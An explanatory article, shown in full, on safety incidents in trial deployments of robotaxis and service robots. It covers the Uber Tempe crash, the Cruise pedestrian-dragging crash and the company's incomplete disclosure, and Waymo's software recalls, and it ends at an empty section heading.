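# Safety incidents in trial deployments of self-driving vehicles and service robots

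## What counts as a trial deployment, and what counts as a safety incident?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving under stated conditions. Companies first tested these systems on public roads with an employee behind the wheel. Some now use them in robotaxis, which carry passengers for hire. Many robotaxis are driverless, meaning that nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. The largest American operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Service robots, which work outside factory production, have moved onto pavements and into shops, restaurants and public events. Most of the people around these machines (other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, spectators) never agreed to take part in a test.

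### From the test track to the paid ride

Developers usually bring a driving system to the public in five stages. They begin on a closed track, where staff can set up a hazard and repeat it. They then move to public roads with a safety driver, a person in the vehicle whose job is to watch the system and take over when it errs. In the third stage, they remove the safety driver and test the vehicle driverless, often with only their own employees as riders. They then open a limited public service, usually for a fare and in part of one city. Finally, they expand to more streets, higher speeds, worse weather and new cities.

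California regulations set minimum test mileages for the middle stages of this sequence. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 driverless before it applies to deploy commercially. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles at each stage, with 200,000 of the total in California, according to the law firm summary Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Fifty thousand miles, roughly what an American motorist drives in four years, is enough to expose common faults but far too little to expose rare ones.

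The stages can overlap. Nuro, which develops driving systems, began road tests with safety drivers for its San Francisco Bay Area robotaxi service in December 2025, and by April 2026 employees of its partner Uber were hailing rides through the Uber app. Nuro now holds one permit for driverless testing and another for carrying passengers with a safety driver aboard, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Companies also return to earlier stages. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburban Phoenix in 2020, but Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) explains that the company started again in downtown Phoenix with employees as riders and specialists behind the wheel. More recently, Waymo put a specialist back in the car for a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, while it prepared employee-only driverless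 rides in four new cities. A stage therefore describes a particular vehicle running particular software in a particular place, rather than a whole company.

Whether a company charges fares does not settle whether its trial is over, although California's legal definitions suggest that it does. Before the 2026 amendments, the California Code of Regulations defined "testing" as operation by a manufacturer's own people to assess and validate the technology, and counted carrying passengers for a fee as "deployment". The CPUC, which regulates passenger service in the state, makes a similar distinction. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* bars companies from charging for rides in test vehicles but lets holders of deployment permits charge, with or without a safety driver.

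Engineering continues past that line, though. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a repeating cycle in which software flags poor driving on the commercial fleet's trips, and the company generates better alternatives as training data, tests the retrained system in simulation and releases it to the cars. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) goes further, arguing that driving without a human exposes new situations that simulation and supervised driving tend to hide. If that is right, the first people to meet those situations are passengers and passers-by. The California regulator seems to expect this, as the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* treats the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, as a document that manufacturers must keep refining for as long as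 the system exists.

Every carmaker now updates its software, so updates alone do not make a deployment a trial. The difference between a trial and an established service is one of degree. A service is still a trial when its operator depends on public operation to discover unknown kinds of failure and is still widening the conditions in which its vehicles run. Both are true of Waymo, which has more driverless experience than any of its American rivals.

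### Levels, conditions and safe stops

Regulators take their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but the person must still watch the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task and counts as an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. Within limited conditions, a Level 4 system also handles its own failures, so anyone aboard is a passenger. A Level 5 system would do the same wherever a typically skilled human could drive. Waymo's cars are Level 4, Level 3 vehicles are very rare, and Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist, according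 to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers.

The levels describe what the manufacturer designed the system to do. SAE International states that no set of tests could verify a level, that a higher number does not mean a better system, and that a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even with a safety driver in it. A company could therefore avoid rules written for Levels 3 to 5 by describing its system as Level 2. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* partly closes this loophole by allowing the department to classify a vehicle on any relevant evidence, including the manufacturer's own demonstrations and media reports.

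A level means little without the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work. One of SAE International's examples is a domain limited to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out nearly everything that makes driving hard. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder driving task.

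When a Level 4 system cannot continue, because a part has failed or it is about to leave its operational design domain, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop in a safe place. The standard allows the vehicle to pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot or stop in its lane, so a robotaxi can block an ambulance while working as designed. If the problem is how to handle a situation, such as an unexpected construction site, the vehicle may first request remote assistance. Staff elsewhere then respond to its queries or suggest a path while the system continues driving.

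### How sensing becomes a plan

AI Engineer, a conference series, summarised the usual sequence from a 2025 talk on Waymo's research. Perception identifies what is around the vehicle, prediction forecasts what will happen next, and planning determines the turns, acceleration and steering. The vehicle repeats this sequence continuously as the scene changes.

Waymo's cars use three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings with laser light, cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A detailed stored map supplies the fixed layout of the road. The system uses the sensor data and the map to identify objects, predict how other road users will move and generate a path. A separate layer of software checks the path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

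Separating detection, prediction and planning helps in sorting out errors, because a fault in each needs a different repair. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van. The system may have failed to detect her, detected her but predicted that she would wait, or correctly predicted that she would cross but planned to pass in front of her anyway.

Some developers use a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data into driving commands, which makes this kind of diagnosis harder. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, objected to relying on such systems, saying that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. Its approach is also closer to these systems than the objection suggests, because it trains its own model end to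 end too. Waymo adds an explicit list of objects and road features in the middle, which engineers can inspect, and the separate check at the end.

### Delivery robots and humanoids

A delivery robot is typically a small wheeled vehicle with a locked compartment that carries food or parcels along pavements at about walking pace. It senses, predicts and plans much as a self-driving car does, but it moves among people on foot, some of whom cannot easily step aside. A humanoid robot has a body shaped roughly like a person's, with arms and usually legs. The public has encountered humanoid robots mostly at performances, races, exhibitions and shop promotions. The SAE levels cover motor vehicles on roadways, so they do not describe either kind of robot.

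It matters a great deal whether a humanoid robot is replaying motions or reacting to its surroundings. For a dance or martial arts display, engineers prepare the sequence of joint movements in advance. The robot may well use sensors in its joints and body to adjust its balance as it performs them, which can look like awareness to a spectator. But unless it also detects people and changes its movement because of them, its arm will swing through the same arc even if a child has walked into the way. Safety then depends on barriers, distance and an operator with a stop button. A robot that does react to people uses cameras or other sensors to find them and slows, stops or steers around them, and it can fail at any of the steps described above for cars. A person may also be steering the robot remotely, which bystanders often cannot tell.

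An emergency stop may also make a humanoid robot fall on someone nearby, because humanoids need power to stand. A car or wheeled robot that loses power can brake and stay where it is.

### Kinds of incident

Most safety incidents fall into six kinds, of which crashes are the best recorded. One event may belong to more than one kind.

- A collision is a physical impact with a person, a vehicle or an object. The range is wide. Until a 2025 change in the federal reporting rules, companies had to log a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park, IIHS notes.
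- Injury without contact occurs when a machine's movement hurts someone it does not strike, such as a passenger in a sudden stop or a cyclist who swerves and falls. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warns riders that they may notice more sudden braking than they are used to.
- A traffic violation is a breach of the rules of the road, whether or not anyone comes to harm. California's 2026 rules let police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.
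- A blocked road or pavement results when a machine stops where others need to pass. For a wheelchair user, a stalled delivery robot can close a pavement completely. California now collects data on what it calls vehicle immobilizations, though only for driverless vehicles.
- A near miss is an event in which people escape harm by a small margin, or only because somebody else reacted in time. These are the hardest to count, since they leave no damage behind. California's new reports of hard braking will catch some of them, along with many stops that were perfectly sensible.
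- Harmful behaviour after a crash makes the injuries worse or gets in the way of rescue. A vehicle might move off while a casualty is lying close to it.

A vehicle can be involved in a crash without causing it. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines involvement broadly. A vehicle is involved if it strikes another road user, or if it contributes, or is alleged to contribute, to another vehicle's impact by the way it steers, brakes or accelerates. A robotaxi that cuts in front of a van and sends it into a lamp post is therefore involved, even if it touches nothing. So is a robotaxi waiting at a red light when a human driver runs into it from behind. IIHS likewise compared crash involvements per mile, without assigning blame. Counting only crashes for which the robotaxi was legally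 at fault would exclude the red-light case, but it would also exclude cases in which the robotaxi braked for no reason and the driver behind, who was following too closely, took the blame.

An invented trip shows how the terms fit together. On a wet evening, a driverless Level 4 robotaxi picks up a passenger in a city where its operational design domain includes rain but not flooded roads. It correctly detects a cyclist beside a parked van, predicts that he will swing out and plans to slow down. Two streets later, a dog runs into the road. The car brakes hard and stops just short of the dog, which is a near miss. The passenger, who has unbuckled her seatbelt to reach a bag, hits her head on the seat in front, which is an injury without contact. The car then commits a traffic violation by failing to recognise a temporary stop sign and driving past it. The road beyond the sign is flooded, so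 the car enters a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane. A bus behind it cannot get past, which makes this a blocked road. A motorist looking at his phone swerves around the bus too late and hits the robotaxi. The robotaxi's behaviour after the crash is also harmful, because its software classes the impact as minor and pulls forward to clear the lane just as the passenger is climbing out, and she falls.

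A court would probably hold the motorist responsible for the collision, although the robotaxi was involved and the place where it had stopped contributed. The passenger's head injury happened earlier, without the car hitting or being hit by anything outside it, so a count of collisions would not include it.

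## What did the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023 reveal?

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a car controlled by an automated driving system. On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. Uber's failures came before the impact, in its software and in how it ran its tests. Cruise's car had almost no chance of avoiding the woman, but it kept driving after hitting her, and the company did not plainly tell its regulators that the car had dragged her.

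### Tempe: the last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US body that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90 with one safety driver behind the wheel, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. The road was dry and had street lighting and a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

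| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere, by turns |
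| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but its software failed to predict her movement correctly. The software based each prediction on an object's earlier positions and on a "goal" that depended on how the object was classified. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. As a result, although the car tracked the pedestrian for several seconds as she moved steadily across the road, the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along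 the next lane.

Uber's software never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured movement, and only if its classification of them stayed the same. Uber knew that people cross roads in the middle of a block, and its training course used motorised dummies on a closed track to prepare safety drivers for jaywalkers.

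The NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of how much room the car had. At first detection it was about 350 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. Police tests showed that it could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, which is 29.6 feet per second squared. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

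The car had about five times the distance it needed to stop. A human driver who took a second and a half to react would have traveled another 97 feet and still stopped in less than half the available distance. Uber had capped its software's braking at about 0.71 g and limited how abruptly the braking could build up. Stopping within those limits takes roughly 135 feet, so the software could have started braking as late as about two seconds before impact and still stopped in time. At that point it was still predicting that a bicycle would continue up the next lane.

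### Braking that Uber had held back

The software did not place Herzberg in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 73 feet away. Stopping from 43 mph takes about 68 feet at full braking force, but brakes need a moment to reach that force. If the car had braked immediately, it would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The software waited one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver was supposed to take over. The car did not alert her when the delay began, and it covered about 61 of the 73 feet before the delay ended. Uber's design then permitted hard braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Since it could not, the system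 sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's cars switched it off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber solved both engineering problems within nine months of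 the crash by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

### The safety driver and her employer

Uber had held back its own system's hard braking and switched off Volvo's, so it was relying on the safety driver. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The cabin camera showed her looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and she had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control.

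Uber had made the safety driver's task harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee, who logged events on a laptop and could also notice hazards. Uber then gave the logging to the driver, on a simplified tablet, so that it could put more cars on the road. Cruise was still using two people per car (Fortune, 2019). Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it reviewed some between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's recordings. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

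The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine. The finding about the driver is fair, since she would probably have prevented the crash had she been watching, but the NTSB gave too little weight to Uber's role. Uber already had evidence that some of its drivers used their phones, and it had weakened or removed the other safeguards that might have caught a hazard when one of them did.

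Uber stopped road testing everywhere the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Testing resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent the supervisor a report. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and let its software brake to soften an unavoidable impact. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised system began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also set up an independent safety department, whose new head had a background in safety management.

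Arizona changed much less. As of November 2019, it still had no special requirements for testing automated cars with a person inside, so another company could have run the same kind of test as Uber.

### San Francisco: a misread impact

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. Much of what is known about its 2023 crash comes from an investigation that Cruise and GM commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The engineering consultancy Exponent supplied a separate technical analysis.

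At about 9.29 p.m. a woman was standing in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets, which she had entered against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver, whom the police later judged most at fault, fled. According to Cruise's published summary of Exponent's findings, its car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. Uber's system had failed to do this with the pedestrian its car hit.

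The robotaxi had almost no time to react. It slowed only marginally before it hit the pedestrian, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, and Smart Cities Dive put the speed at impact at 18.6 mph. Cruise told NHTSA in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car had "braked aggressively". Both descriptions may be accurate, since hard braking removes little speed in a fraction of a second, but Cruise's wording doesn't indicate how little the car slowed.

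The car's left wheel ran over the woman before the car stopped, by which point she was out of view of its lidar. Cruise had programmed its cars either to stay put after a collision or to pull over out of traffic, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. This car misclassified the impact as a side collision and therefore tried to pull over. It moved forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman beneath it. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. It stopped when it detected interference with a wheel. According to one account of a Cruise leadership meeting, it could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

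The car moved to clear the lane, which is usually sensible after a minor crash, but it did so based on a wrong guess about the impact. It had been tracking a pedestrian immediately before the collision and then lost track of her, which should have been reason enough to stay still. Cruise's remote assistance team did not prevent the movement either. One member reported seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet, and another reported that the car was already pulling over. Fortune (2024) noted that the company's investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw.

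The next day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Cruise later estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The United States has about one road death per 80 million miles driven. The two rates measure outcomes of different severity, but a single defect that could cause serious harm at that rate was a substantial risk for a company planning to expand into several more cities.

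### What Cruise told people, and what it left out

Cruise's first public account was unintentionally wrong. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had sent the company a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the woman, according to The Autopian. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives tried to correct them. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a line telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman.

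At 3.45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's movement data that it had probably driven on with the pedestrian underneath, and posted this in a channel with 77 colleagues. Senior leaders discussed the dragging from about 6.45 a.m. and considered correcting the public statement, but decided not to. The press team kept showing reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact, and repeated the "complete stop" claim well into the afternoon. Cruise did not drop that claim until 13 October, a week after Forbes published a local politician's account of the dragging.

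Cruise gave regulators more information than it gave the press, but in a form that was easy to miss. Before the first call with NHTSA on 3 October, a Cruise lawyer described the movement after the impact as the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes in the report commissioned by Cruise. The team planned to play a 45-second video from nine camera angles and answer questions about it, but the presenter's home internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Michigan Public (2024) quoted the lawyers' finding that employees "remained silent" about what the regulators probably could not see.

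The agencies had different experiences:

- NHTSA received the full video within hours of its call. Cruise's written reports left out the dragging at first, and it appeared only in the 30-day report.
- The California DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees said that they had played the full video. A forensic review of the company's systems could not settle the matter.
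- City transport, police and fire officials saw the full video without interruption on 3 October, and Cruise employees said that they discussed the dragging with them.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to government. Cruise's disclosures to NHTSA and the city are evidence against a coordinated plan to hide the dragging from every agency. But the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, observed that the report also contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. The finding on intent looks even weaker because Cruise admitted in November 2024, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal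 investigation.

California had acted much sooner. On 24 October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no set end date, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In its order, California DMV said the omission had hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe. The omission mattered because Cruise kept running driverless cars with the same defect for three weeks after the crash, while officials who could have intervened lacked a clear account of it. Cruise paused driverless operation nationwide on 26 October and in November issued a software recall covering 950 systems. It told NHTSA that the car would have stayed where it was if it had had the update. NHTSA had meanwhile opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, after two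 crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Who was held responsible

Prosecutors charged only the safety driver over the Tempe crash. They decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and the following year they charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had left the self-driving business at the end of 2020, when it sold its unit to a competitor, Aurora.

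At Cruise, the company and its management bore the consequences. Vogt left, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications. Nine more people left in December 2023, including leaders in the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce and created the post of chief safety officer. GM sent its own managers to help run legal affairs and communications.

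The fines were small. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million penalty in California and had offered $75,000. The CPUC settled for $112,500. Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in its settlement with the prosecutors. By then, GM had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage than the fines because it immediately ended driverless service in the company's main market.

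Cruise returned to some cities in 2024 with safety drivers, but it never reopened its driverless service to the public. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi programme, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for private cars.

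## Why did Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses and enter closed roads?

Waymo kept expanding after Cruise gave up its robotaxis, and its cars began to encounter situations that had been rare in earlier trials. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed five software recalls because its cars drove past stopped school buses, failed to stop for floodwater, entered closed freeway lanes or did not stay stopped for police. In a software recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and usually fixes it with an update. Waymo can install these updates without taking its cars off the road for long.

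| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past school buses with their stop signals active | Update installed 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy in development at filing |
| 26E035 | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Update installed 16 to 29 June 2026 |
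| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| Companion to 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 (as reported) | Did not stay stopped for hand signals at intersections | Update completed 6 November 2026 |

Because Waymo wrote these notices itself, they are good evidence of what the company admits and when it acted, but weaker evidence on anything it did not count or had not yet worked out. Waymo left the "cause of the defect" field on NHTSA's form blank in the first three notices, though it gave parts of the explanation under other headings.

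### School buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a hinged sign on the side of the bus) is extended. The rule protects children crossing in front of the bus, where approaching drivers may not see them until they step out.

Waymo's cars did respond to the buses. The failure came after a car had stopped, or while it was stopping. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software includes features that keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", among them public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a changed method for predicting what other road users intended to do. After that, some encounters went as follows:

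1. The car slowed or stopped for the school bus, as it should.
2. Using the new predictions, the software determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The software ranked clearing the way above staying still.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

The software already had the features for clearing the way before August, and they had not caused this problem. They make sense at an ordinary bus stop, where a car that blocks a bus should move. The new prediction method triggered them in a situation where they should have had no effect. Waymo tests new software in simulation before releasing it, so either its simulations did not include this kind of encounter or nobody caught the result.

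The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. Police issued the first related citation three days later. In October Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing buses more often and found the fault. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews events on the road, decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The last cars received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The chronology Waymo gave NHTSA lists no restriction during those weeks on driving near schools or when school buses run. Waymo's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, made its decision on 2 December,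 after every car had the update.

The update changed the ranking in the third step, so a car should no longer move out of the way when it ought to stay still for a school bus. Waymo also mentioned other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses, but did not mention correcting the prediction method. If the software still sometimes predicts that the car is blocking a bus, only the new ranking keeps the car in place.

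Waymo told NHTSA that no collisions had resulted, and that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars drove past the buses. Being able to brake for a child makes a car much less dangerous, but sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind a bus, and the law makes drivers wait so that a child's safety does not depend on anyone's reaction time. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

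The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Waymo knew of 12 citations that it had traced to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and the Atlanta public schools another six. These figures need not conflict, since a district can record a violation for which the police issue no citation, and Waymo counted only citations linked to this one fault. Suppose that all 25 violations the districts documented ended without a collision. If each pass carried a collision risk *p*, the chance of seeing no collisions would be (1 − *p*)²⁵, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 0.11. The record would therefore be statistically compatible with a collision in one pass out of nine. The real risk was probably far lower, but 25 passes are too few to show how much lower.

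Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison is reasonable for judging how much harm the fault added, though Waymo's notice gave no figures. It is less useful for judging the fault itself, because a motorist who passes a school bus has made one bad decision, whereas all 3,067 driverless cars in the fleet had this fault and any of them could pass another bus illegally.

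### Floodwater

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road where the water was too deep to cross. The car detected that the water might be impassable but kept driving at reduced speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as one in which its cars may slow for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads without stopping. A car that enters such water can lose control.

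Waymo did not explain why the speed of the road made a difference. One plausible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it, and most standing water on a road is shallow enough to drive through. A designer might well therefore have the car slow down rather than stop. That choice is dangerous when the water is deep, and a car's sensors can measure the surface of water much more easily than its depth.

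The school bus fault had been in the software for 11 weeks before Waymo began to correct it. The flood recall covers software going back to 17 March 2022, and nothing in the notice suggests that an update introduced the behaviour. It seems to have been a design limitation for four years, and it became apparent as Waymo's cars drove more miles, on faster roads and in more kinds of weather.

Waymo reacted to this event much faster than it had to the first school bus cases. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided on a recall. By then it had narrowed the operational design domain, so that the cars would be less likely to meet the situation they handled badly, but it had not repaired the software. The restrictions work only as well as Waymo can predict where water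 will collect, and a burst water main on a dry day might fall outside any weather rule.

NHTSA did not consider the restrictions sufficient. In a letter of 11 May, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report describing one. Waymo had told the agency that it was developing the final remedy but had not given a date.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's first public freeway rides were in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, in two places and in two ways. Waymo described both ways in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

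In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. The cars did not recognise the signs. Because the closures had been planned in advance, better information about them could have kept the cars away even if the software still could not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made what it called operational mitigations, which improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

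Those measures did not prevent seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area from driving between the cones that marked a lane closure and into active construction lanes on 18 May. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The notice does not identify those hazards or give the number of entries due to each cause. A passenger in one of the cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where several lanes were coming together. His account fits the second explanation, though a passenger cannot know what the software had detected.

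The second explanation also resembles the school bus fault. In both cases the software ranked a sound reason to move (clearing the way for a bus, or keeping clear of another hazard) above a stronger reason not to. A driver who swerves through a gap in the cones may be right to do so to avoid a collision, but not because the traffic ahead is awkward, and not if they then continue at speed past people working on the road. The software has to rank these reasons correctly in each new situation, and its designers cannot list every situation beforehand.

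Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a confusing set of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead others, whereas a human driver may notice a mistake that the previous driver missed. Waymo's notice doesn't include the times or exact locations of the entries, so it is impossible to tell how many of them a faster warning from the first car could have prevented, but the clustering suggests that such a warning would be very useful.

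Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, a day after the Bay Area entries. The Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. NHTSA's acknowledgement dates the first version of the notice to 12 June. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the company stressed it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had told state and federal regulators without being asked. The dates support this, and Waymo deserves credit for acting faster than Cruise, which kept its driverless cars running for three weeks after its crash.

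The June update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Alongside the update, Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and made its remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

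### Eleven more entries

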